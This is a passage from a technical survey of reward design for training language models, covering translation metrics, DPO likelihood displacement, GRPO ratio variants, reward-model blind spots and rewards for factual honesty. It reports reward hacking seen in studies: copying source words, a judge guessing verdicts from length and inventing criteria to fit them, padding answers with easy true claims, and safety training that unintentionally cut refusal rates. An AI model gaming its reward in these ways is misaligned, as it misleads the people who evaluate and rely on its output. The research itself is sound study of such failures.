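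Word alignment is a rare reward that responds directly to a missing word. If each of the twelve words in a dosage source had exactly one counterpart, a translation without "not" would have an F1 of 0.957 and lose about 0.9 points of reward. Omitting "per" would lower the reward by the same amount, so the score doesn't penalise dangerous omissions more than others. Writing "g" for "mg" might not lower it at all, since the alignment model is likely to pair two units of weight.

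*Translation with Thought* (2026) reports a similar failure. Training on COMET-type metrics alone led a model to write vague paraphrases and copy words from the source, and its BLEU score fell rapidly. The fall in BLEU would be weak evidence by itself, because BLEU also penalises correct paraphrases, but copied source words are clearly an error. As in the other studies, a reward that combined several signals prevented the decline.

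### Rewards for marked spans

Most of these rewards still score the whole translation with a single number, so the penalty for one wrong word can also fall on the correct ones. A metric that marks errors makes it possible to apply the penalty to the wrong word.

*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) did this with xCOMET. The model writes a translation, xCOMET marks and grades the errors, and a fixed scale converts the grades into a reward for every token. All tokens in a marked stretch get the same reward. The preferred scale gives 8 to a correct token, 4 to a token in a minor error, 2 in a major error and 1 in a critical error. If xCOMET marked the error in version (b) correctly, the "g" that replaced "mg" would get 1 and every other token would get 8.

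Even the critical error gets a positive reward, but the training method, PPO, compares each reward with the one it predicted at that point. A token that gets 1 where PPO predicted nearly 8 therefore becomes less probable.

The researchers compared rewards for individual tokens with rewards for whole sentences, both from xCOMET. For the translation model NLLB, the COMET-22 score on English–German news was 87.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, 87.2 after further training with sentence rewards and 88.3 after further training with token rewards. For Tower, a larger model tested on newer texts, the corresponding scores were 72.2, 72.7 and 74.7.

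The difference was smaller in human ratings. Two professional translators rated 200 of the NLLB translations from 0 to 100. The model trained with token rewards averaged 66.9 and 56.1, and the one trained with sentence rewards averaged 66.8 and 57.6. Both scored slightly higher than the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning. COMET-22 is closely related to xCOMET, so its scores may overstate the gain, as scores from related metrics did in the work of Kovacs and colleagues.

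A second human evaluation, using Tower and a sample that included much longer texts, did favour token rewards, by 2.3 points. The advantage was larger for the longer texts. This makes sense, because a single score for a long passage does little to show which words were wrong.

### Testing the severity scale

Ramos and colleagues also tested five reward scales in English–French translation with NLLB. In the table, the penalty for an error is the difference between its reward and the reward for a correct token. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 86.01 on COMET-22.

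| Scale | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | Critical penalty as a multiple of minor | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 87.17 |
| Based on MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 25 | 85.97 |
| Their own, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 7 | 85.90 |
| Right or wrong only | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 85.87 |
| Based on MQM, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 82.20 |

Only Ramos and colleagues' own scale clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning. All five scales used the same detector, so locating the errors was not enough. The researchers conclude that gradual steps between the grades make learning more stable, but that can't fully explain the result, because their reversed scale has steps of the same sizes in the opposite order and did no better than the right-or-wrong scale.

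The sign of the reward may also matter. On the MQM-based scale, a correct token scores zero, so dropping a word is not penalised unless xCOMET marks the words around the gap. On the winning scale, leaving out a correct token loses 8 points. This could discourage omissions such as the lost "not" in version (a), but it could also encourage padding. Ramos and colleagues say that PPO's limits on the size of each update help to contain the bias towards length.

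The best-scoring scale is poorly suited to safety. It penalises a critical error less than twice as heavily as a minor one, so two minor errors outweigh a mistranslation that multiplies a dose by a thousand. Heavier penalties for critical errors may still be worthwhile. The comparison used average metric scores on ordinary talks, where critical errors are probably rare, so a scale that prevented half of them might barely change the average. To choose a scale for medical texts, researchers would need to count the critical errors that remain after training with each one.

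### TranslateGemma

Google has since used span rewards in a published family of translation models. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (January 2026) describes models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Google fine-tuned its general Gemma 3 models on translations and then trained them with five rewards. MetricX scored each whole translation without a reference. AutoMQM, a Gemma 3 model fine-tuned on human MQM annotations, marked and graded errors. The other three measured character overlap with a reference, natural wording and general abilities such as following instructions.

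For each token, training adds the signal from the sentence scores, which is shared by the whole output, to the signal from any error marked at that token. AutoMQM uses the default MQM weights, so if it marks "take" in version (a) as a major error, that token receives a penalty of 5 in addition to the sentence-level signal. If AutoMQM misses the error, only the sentence-level signal remains, and MetricX may have missed the error too.

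Professional translators compared the 27-billion-parameter TranslateGemma with Gemma 3 of the same size in ten language pairs. TranslateGemma made fewer or less serious errors in seven pairs and was about level in two, both with German as the target language. On a different test set, its MetricX score for English–German had improved a lot, from 1.63 to 1.19 penalty points, so this is another case where a metric score improved but human ratings did not.

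Japanese–English translation got worse, from 11.6 to 13.4 penalty points. Google traced this to mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became less common. Names are a weak point Amrhein and Sennrich found in COMET, and a reward that underrates such errors would produce this result. But Google's rewards came from different models, and the report doesn't establish the cause. The comparison is with the original Gemma 3, so it also can't separate the effect of the span rewards from the effects of the fine-tuning and the other rewards.

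### Missed errors and wrong grades

With span rewards, training no longer has to find the wrong word by comparing whole sentences, but the rewards depend on an error detector, and detectors still miss most errors. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of language models as translation evaluators, tested two detectors that list errors in the MQM style. They found 20% and 22% of all the errors people had marked, and 40% and 43% of the major ones. Neither Ramos and colleagues nor Google used these detectors, but the results give an idea of how hard errors are to detect.

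If a detector finds 40% of major errors and the penalty is 5 points, a major error lowers the score by 2 points on average. If the misses were random, training would still push in the right direction, only more slowly. Systematic misses are more dangerous because the model is never penalised for some types of error. If the detector always overlooks wrong digits, for example, any change that makes a sentence more fluent will raise its score, even if it makes the numbers wrong.

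Detectors also misjudge severity. *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (2026) describes a Chinese translation that renders "straightforward" too literally. Human annotators marked two minor errors, while a model without special training marked one long major error. With the default weights, the model's label would deduct 5 points for this awkward phrase, the same as for a reversed dose limit.

Developers could add a separate grade for critical errors with a 25-point penalty, but this would also multiply the harm from false alarms. In *Beyond Prompts*, between a third and a half of the major errors reported by the two evaluators did not match a major error marked by a person. If a detector were equally unreliable about critical errors, much of the heavier penalty would fall on harmless wording, which the model might learn to avoid.

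## Preference training and reinforcement learning in general language models

Developers of general language models also train on whole outputs, using either people's choices between two answers or rewards for answers the model has written. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fine-tuning on example answers updates the model token by token, while preference training works on complete responses and also teaches the model which responses to avoid.

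### DPO on two answers that differ in one word

Preference data consist of prompts, each with one answer that a person or a model preferred and one that they rejected. The older method trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the language model on its scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. In slightly rearranged form, the loss that *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) gives is

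loss = −log σ(m)

m = β × [gain(preferred) − gain(rejected)]

The gain of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before DPO began. The function σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) rises from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the training. The loss falls whenever the preferred answer's gain increases relative to the rejected answer's gain.

The starting probabilities are constants, so the gradient of the loss is

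−β × σ(−m) × [gradient of log P(preferred) − gradient of log P(rejected)]

Suppose the preferred answer is the reference dosage sentence and the rejected one is version (a), which lacks "not". Both sentences begin with "Most patients should", so those three tokens add the same terms to both log-probabilities, and these terms cancel.

At the fourth position, the probabilities of "not" and "take" come from the same distribution. The gradient of each word's log-probability is the cross-entropy gradient with its sign reversed. Subtracting the gradient for "take" from the gradient for "not" leaves 1 for "not", −1 for "take" and 0 for every other word. Training therefore raises the logit of "not", lowers that of "take" by the same amount, and doesn't change that of "never". Minimum risk training has the same effect when its pool holds only these two sentences, but DPO doesn't require the model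 to sample them first.

After the edit, the pushes on the words no longer cancel exactly, because the words follow different contexts. DPO makes "more" more likely after "should not take" and less likely after "should take". The second change is useful because it frees probability for "no", as in "should take no more than 5 mg". DPO also needlessly makes "per" less likely after "should take more than 5 mg". If "per" has a probability of 0.2 there, the push on its logit is 0.8, nearly as large as the push on "take". But the two contexts are so similar that the model probably represents them in much the same way, so the opposite pushes on "per" should mostly cancel.

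For version (b), the first eight tokens cancel, and the training signal falls on "mg", "g" and the few words after them. DPO is therefore well suited to teaching small distinctions if the training pairs differ only in those distinctions. When two answers differ from the first word onward, nothing cancels exactly, and the signal is spread over every word of the rejected answer.

### When the preferred answer loses probability

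A language model computes each token's logit by multiplying a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, by a list of numbers stored for that token. If each logit could move separately, "not" would always become more probable, but changing the hidden state moves all the logits at once.

Suppose the answer is a single word, with "No" preferred and "Never" rejected. One number in the hidden state represents negativity, and the stored values for it are 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". To increase the lead of "No" over "Never", training has to lower the number in the hidden state. If that number falls by 1, the probabilities change as follows.

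| Word | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −2 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Never | −3 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Yes | +2 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

"No" was 8.5 times as probable as "Never" and is now 23 times as probable. With β at 0.1, this change lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.64, even though the model now usually answers "Yes".

These numbers are invented, but Razin, Malladi and colleagues found the same effect in real models in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They call it likelihood displacement when the preferred answer becomes less probable even though the loss falls. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred words, then ran DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training for some of the pairs, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

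| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Notable words with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |

The last row has the largest fall but is the least worrying, because the notable gains went to other ways of writing "yes". In the harmful cases, the two words in each pair had similar meanings. This pattern suggests that preferring the reference to version (a) is fairly safe, since their meanings are opposite. It would be riskier if a rater preferred "should not take" to "should never take" because it sounds less stern, although Razin and colleagues did not test sentences like these.

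They did find the effect in safety training. They took two models that already refused most harmful requests and had each write two answers to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests. They labeled refusals as preferred over answers that complied, and used a reward model to choose between two answers of the same kind. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another.

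On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on new prompts were similar. The training was meant to teach only refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drops.

### Similarity scores and other remedies

To find the pairs that cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let S(answer) be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of an answer. Then

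CHES = S(preferred) · S(rejected) − S(preferred) · S(preferred)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The first term estimates how far pushing the rejected answer down drags the preferred one down with it. The second estimates how far the direct push on the preferred answer lifts it. The full theory gives every pair of positions its own coefficient, and the score replaces them all with 1 because most of them turned out to be positive.

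Razin and colleagues tested the score on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat preferences, by training models on groups of 512 pairs with low, middling or high scores. The preferred answers lost more probability when scores were higher, and became more probable when scores were low. Pal and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that pairs with few differing words caused the losses, but edit distance did not predict the losses here. That is reassuring for one-word edits, though even the closest pairs in general chat data probably differ by more than a word.

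CHES can't separate good from bad pairs of one-word answers. Each answer's sum of hidden states contains only the state after the prompt, so the two sums are identical and the score is zero, both for "No" over "Never" and for "Yes" over "No". The numbers stored for the words themselves matter in these cases, but the score leaves them out.

Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs in the refusal data with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling, and keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked similarly. The filter tended to discard pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers, as intended. It might also discard some of the pairs most useful for preventing small errors. For example, the reference and version (b) have nearly the same hidden states, so their score would be close to zero, which is probably high for the length-adjusted measure.

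Another remedy adds a cross-entropy term for the preferred answer. In the refusal experiment this prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rates more. DPO-Positive, the variant that Pal and colleagues proposed, instead changes the margin m to

m = β × [gain(preferred) − gain(rejected) − λ × max(0, −gain(preferred))]

The last term is zero unless the preferred answer has become less probable than it was at the start of training. In the invented example, the gain of "No" is −1.29. With λ set to 5, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.00 instead of falling to 0.64, so training would reverse that step. While the penalty is active, the opening words that two answers share no longer cancel, and training also pushes up the probability of each of those words.

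Researchers were still working on displacement in 2026. *Gradient-Gated DPO* distinguishes a fall in the probability of both answers from two related patterns, in which probability concentrates on outputs the model already favoured or very unlikely answers become far less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for versions of the loss that don't drive both answers' probabilities towards zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes using ambiguous pairs differently, by making small changes to the model and favouring those that make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. That test would reject the step from "No" to "Yes" in the example, because "No" lost probability.

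*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses preference accuracy, a common check on DPO that measures how often training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. This check would miss the problem, because the model in the example scores perfectly on its one pair.

### One reward for a 500-token answer

A widely used method of reinforcement learning is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several of the model's answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

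A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in an answer is assigned the whole answer's advantage. Suppose a model writes eight 500-token answers about a medicine. Seven are correct and get a reward of 1. The eighth says the medicine is "safe" in pregnancy instead of "unsafe" and gets 0. Its advantage is −2.65, while the other seven each get 0.38. Training penalizes all 500 tokens of the eighth answer with equal weight, so the reversed word gets one five-hundredth of the penalty.

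As in minimum risk training, only comparison with the other answers can single out the word that reverses the meaning. If all eight answers were identical up to that word, the updates to everything before it would cancel, as they do with a matched pair in DPO. But real answers differ from the first sentence onwards, so the updates to a harmless phrase cancel only over many groups, when the phrase appears equally often in good and bad answers.

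Training can tolerate much of this noise. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, updated a model on a random fifth of the tokens in its mathematical solutions. The model reached 42.6% accuracy, compared with 43.6% when trained on every token. The signal in mathematics therefore seems to be spread over many tokens. A single reversed word is a harder case, because a random fifth of the tokens would exclude it four times in five.

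Dividing by the standard deviation affects how strongly training penalizes such a word, because it gives more weight to groups in which nearly all the answers got the same reward. In the example, it triples the advantage of the bad answer, from −0.875 to −2.65. In an evenly split group, it only doubles the size of the advantages, from 0.5 to 1. Some researchers remove the division because they regard this weighting as a bias, as Lambert explains, but the weighting favours learning from rare errors.

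The length of the answer also matters. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers. If two answers have equal advantages, a reversed word therefore gets ten times as much weight in the loss in a 50-token answer as in a 500-token one. A variant called DAPO removes this difference by averaging over all the tokens in the group.

PPO, the older method that researchers have used with span rewards in translation, can give each token different credit even when only the whole answer has a reward. It trains a value model to predict the final reward at every point in the text, then compares successive predictions. If the prediction drops from 0.9 to 0.1 when "safe" appears, that word gets a penalty of 0.8. This works only if the value model detects the reversal. GRPO has no value model, which saves memory and avoids the difficulty of training one. According to Lambert,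 nobody has established a good way to do that.

### Three meanings of "token-level"

"Token-level" and "sequence-level" can describe three different things about a method: the unit that gets a reward, how the method divides credit among tokens, and the unit of a probability ratio used as a correction.

The ratio is necessary because developers usually take several training steps on one batch of answers, and after the first step the model differs slightly from the one that generated them. The ratio compares the text's current probability with its probability when it was generated. If the ratio moves too far from 1 in the direction training was pushing, clipping prevents that text from pushing it further.

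Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, changed only the ratio. Their method, GSPO, keeps GRPO's rewards and advantages. For GRPO, the quantity that training increases is

average over answers of [average over tokens of min(w × A, clip(w) × A)]

w = probability of the token now / probability of the token when written

and for GSPO it is

average over answers of min(s × A, clip(s) × A)

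s = (probability of the answer now / probability of the answer when written)^(1/length)

The "clip" function replaces any ratio outside a chosen range with the nearest end of that range. At the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1 and the two methods make identical updates.

Suppose the word "safe" comes at position 200 of the bad answer, and training has since halved its probability, from 0.3 to 0.15, without changing any other token's probability. The table includes a third ratio, from a method called CTPO.

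| Method | Reward | Credit | Ratio before the word | At the word | After the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | whole answer | same for every token | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| GSPO | whole answer | same for every token | 0.9986 | 0.9986 | 0.9986 |
| CTPO | whole answer | same for every token | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

None of these ratios identifies the wrong word, but they do affect when training stops penalizing an answer's tokens. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the lower limit on the ratio for a bad answer was 0.8 for GRPO and 0.9997 for GSPO. GRPO would stop penalizing "safe" once the word had lost 20% of its probability, but would keep penalizing the other 499 tokens. GSPO would stop penalizing the entire answer once "safe" had lost about 14%. GSPO therefore stops penalizing the harmless words sooner, but it also stops penalizing the wrong one slightly sooner.

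### The dispute over the ratio

Zheng and colleagues argue that the training objective should use the same unit as the reward. GRPO computes each token's ratio from one sampled token, which they consider too little to correct for a changed model. They think the ratio only adds noise, which builds up over long answers and can make training collapse beyond recovery.

The main evidence for GSPO comes from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its subnetworks, or experts, for each token. After a single training step, about 10% of the experts activated for the same answer had changed, which made the token ratios swing widely. GSPO trained this model properly without the special procedure that GRPO needed. It also learned faster, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Alibaba used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

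Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, doubt that the ratio matters much as a correction. They removed it from the update in a GRPO-like method but still used it to decide which tokens to clip. A small Qwen model learned school mathematics almost exactly as well as before, but training collapsed without clipping. They suspect that GSPO's ratio is also unnecessary and report preliminary results that support this.

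Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that both ratios are wrong. The chance of reaching a given token depends on the tokens before it, not on those after it. The correct ratio at position t is therefore the product of the token ratios from 1 to t, which CTPO uses. Because these products vary more as the text gets longer, CTPO also widens the clipping range towards the end of the answer.

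They compared the methods on four sets of competition mathematics, with models that could run Python code.

| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Average accuracy, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.2% | 54.6% |
| GSPO | 47.7% | 55.5% |
| CTPO with a fixed clipping range | not reported | 55.7% |
| CTPO | 51.4% | 58.8% |

With a fixed clipping range, the correct ratio beat GSPO by only 0.2 points on the larger model, and widening the range added another 3.1. This suggests that the larger model's gain came mainly from clipping, which fits Yao and colleagues' account better, although Zhang and colleagues present the results as support for the correct ratio.

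*HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) also found a small gap between GRPO and GSPO when training a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The two methods scored within 1.4 points of each other on all six mathematics benchmarks. GSPO was ahead on three, GRPO was ahead on two, and they tied on one. Lai-Dang and Shin's own method, which computes a ratio for each segment of an answer, generally did better than either. But it also gives more credit to segments where the model was uncertain, so the gain may not come from the ratio. If a model confidently reversed an instruction, that weighting would put less weight on the segment containing the error, when it should put more.

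The ratio probably matters for keeping large mixture-of-experts models stable, and matters less for smaller dense models. Changing how credit is divided among tokens can improve accuracy by itself. Li and colleagues gradually moved weight from tokens that draw on a few earlier words to tokens that draw on many, which raised average accuracy from 34.4% to as much as 37.4%. All of these experiments used problems with checkable answers, and none counted small errors in long prose.

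### Whether reward models notice one wrong word

Comparing answers can isolate a reversed word only if the answers receive different rewards. Outside mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from a reward model or a language model acting as a judge.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model gave a score of 4.48 to an answer that correctly said the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", a different phenomenon, lowered the score to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer, which ended with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66.

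If these three answers formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be about −0.65, −0.76 and 1.41. Training would push the model away from the correct answer almost as hard as from the short wrong one, and towards the long wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse by turning a difference of 0.18 points into a strong signal.

To test this more widely, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write both the right and wrong answers for most of their prompts, so that a reward model could not pick the right answer by recognising a stronger writer. For factual questions, they had GPT-4o insert errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. Each answer came in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. The leading reward models chose the right answer about 70% of the time overall, compared with 50% for guessing. When the wrong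 answer had the more elaborate style, a leading model's accuracy fell to 46.6%. These averages also cover mathematics, programming and safety, where the two answers often differ by much more than a word.

Language models used as judges had similar trouble. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) damaged 2,400 answers in 22 ways, and on average the five judges they tested missed the loss of quality more than half the time. Tests like this may even overstate how well judges detect errors, because Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that reward models caught inserted errors more easily than errors that models had made naturally, much as detectors of translation errors do.

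A judge may choose better between two answers if it first has to say how they differ. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to list the differences, separate those that matter from those of style, turn the important ones into criteria, and only then choose. For the reference and version (a), the list would have one entry, the missing "not".

The model scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, and GPT-4o scored 72.5%. On the factual questions, the scores were 73.1% and 67.2%. GPT-4o and the other commercial judge in the comparison date from 2024, so the result doesn't show how well the strongest current models would do. Success on easier comparisons is also a poor guide to success on subtle ones. ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, scored 90.4% on the original RewardBench, where the better answer is usually more obvious, but only 67.7% on RM-Bench.

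Chen and colleagues trained their judge with GRPO and had the same problem of a single reward for a long text. When they rewarded only the final verdict, the judge's accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.5% to 71.8%. The share of correct verdicts reached without the right evidence rose from 11.5% to 21.6%, because the judge learned to guess from features such as length and to generate criteria that fitted its guess.

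They then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for how well the listed differences matched a prepared list. A correct verdict received little reward if its reasons were irrelevant, and a wrong verdict received none regardless of its reasons. Correct verdicts without the right evidence fell to 5.1%. A large Qwen model wrote the prepared lists and another model did the matching, so the figure partly measures agreement with Qwen about which differences matter.

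## Honesty: grading whole answers or single claims

When a patient asks a language model about a medicine, the answer may contain twenty factual claims, and there is no source text to compare them with. Researchers often grade such answers by having one model split the text into claims and another check each claim against web pages. They then combine the verdicts into one reward, using a rule that determines how much a false claim lowers it.

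### One false claim in twenty

Suppose an answer contains nineteen correct claims and one false claim, that the medicine is safe in pregnancy. If the reward is the share of claims that the evidence supports, the answer gets 0.95. If a single contradicted claim fails the whole answer, it gets 0. The table also shows a smoothed share, which is the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims.

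| Answer | Share supported | Smoothed share | Any contradiction gives 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 claims, all right | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 20 claims, one reversed | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 20 claims, ten reversed | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0 |
| The 19 right claims alone | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 40 claims, one reversed | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0 |
| One safe claim | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | undefined | 0 | 1 |

If the score is the plain share of correct claims, a false claim lowers it less as the answer gets longer, so a model can reduce the effect of the pregnancy error by adding twenty harmless true claims. An extra claim raises the expected share whenever it is more likely to be right than the answer's average claim. A model that is wrong half the time therefore gains by adding a claim it is 60% sure of, while the same addition would lower the expected share of a model at 0.95.

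Under the all-or-nothing rule, one false claim loses the whole reward, and further false claims make no difference. Adding a claim can never raise the reward. If each of twenty claims independently has a 95% chance of being right, the whole answer is right only 36% of the time, whereas an answer with one such claim succeeds 95% of the time and an empty answer always does. The rule therefore encourages short or empty answers. A model can also maximise the plain share of correct claims by stating only the fact it is surest of, so rewarding that share has a similar but weaker effect.

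The two rules also treat missing evidence differently. A false claim that no retrieved page mentions is not penalized if only contradictions count, but it lowers the share of supported claims. So does a true claim that the search failed to confirm. Neither rule weights errors by harm, so a wrong approval date is penalized as much as the pregnancy error.

### Why guessing pays

The best-known argument about grading and honesty concerns single questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that next-token training produces hallucinations and that the usual tests then cause them to persist. They use "hallucination" to mean any plausible falsehood, not only the unrelated translations described earlier.

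The first half of the argument treats a language model as a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that if the model is roughly calibrated and false statements far outnumber valid ones, its rate of false output is at least about twice its classification error rate. Birthdays follow no pattern, and each person has 364 wrong ones, so a model can't tell right from wrong for birthdays it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

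Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But if a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining scores 0, while a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded this way.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

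p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. A model that is 80% sure should answer at the first two thresholds and abstain at the third.

A grader could apply the same points to every claim in a long answer. At a threshold of 0.95 the penalty is 19, so the answer about the medicine would score 19 − 19 = 0, the same as silence. Unlike the share, this rule applies the same standard to every claim, whatever the rest of the answer contains. It still lets enough small truths offset a dangerous falsehood, as additive penalty points do in translation. Kalai and colleagues instead fit long answers into their theory by counting any answer with at least one falsehood as an error, though they say it would be natural to consider degrees of error.

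### Tests of the argument

The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each answered 4,326 factual questions, with and without a safeguard that had the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed.

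The safeguard reduced errors, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four models scored worse at penalties of 3 and 9 than a model that never answers.

Smaller models barely respond to the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

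Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. Training one of them on examples with stated thresholds did not make it follow new thresholds consistently. A high abstention rate can therefore be a response to wording, and stating the rule in a test isn't enough to make a model follow it.

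These results concern the remedy more than the diagnosis. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects more directly that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, without separating them by experiment. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that their argument is strongest for multiple-choice tests, where even a blind guess has a fair chance of being right. On open-ended questions, guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

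*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports that training with a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the claim that incentives matter, but it doesn't show how much of the existing problem they explain.

### Rewarding the share of supported claims

Long answers need a reward that also discourages saying too little or straying from the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built one from three terms:

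reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first term is the smoothed share of supported claims, the second rewards detail, and the third checks relevance and general quality. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on example answers with written-out reasoning, then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 questions, sampling four answers to each. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

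| Reward | Share supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding only the share of correct claims made the answers less relevant here, though not less informative, as one might expect. In an early experiment, a model that knew little about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes instead listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answers may have stayed long partly because the smoothing gives a single correct claim a score of only 0.5. The detail term made the answers drift further off topic, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues left it out of their main model.

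The detail term also makes it worthwhile to add less certain claims. For the answer with nineteen right claims and one reversed, adding another claim is worthwhile under the smoothed share alone if the claim is at least 90% likely to be right. With λ at 0.1, that threshold falls to 82%.

The main model still made about eleven unsupported claims per answer, half as many as before. All the measurements are automatic. The reward and the evaluation used versions of the same claim checker, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what that checker tends to accept.

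### Voiding the answer for one contradiction

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested the stricter rule. Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each prompt. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then compared each whole answer with the most relevant passages and scored the answer 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" also scored 1.

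After training with this strict reward, the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% when the reward was the share of supported claims. The difference was larger for short questions, where the share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6% with the strict reward and to 42.3% with the other.

The answers got shorter, mostly because they contained fewer errors. Biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On a set of questions about obscure facts, the model abstained 55% of the time, and its accuracy when it answered rose from 22% to 40%.

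A separate penalty for moving away from the original model kept the answers from shrinking. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened this penalty, the model got the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers. The all-or-nothing reward therefore depends on something else to keep the answers informative.

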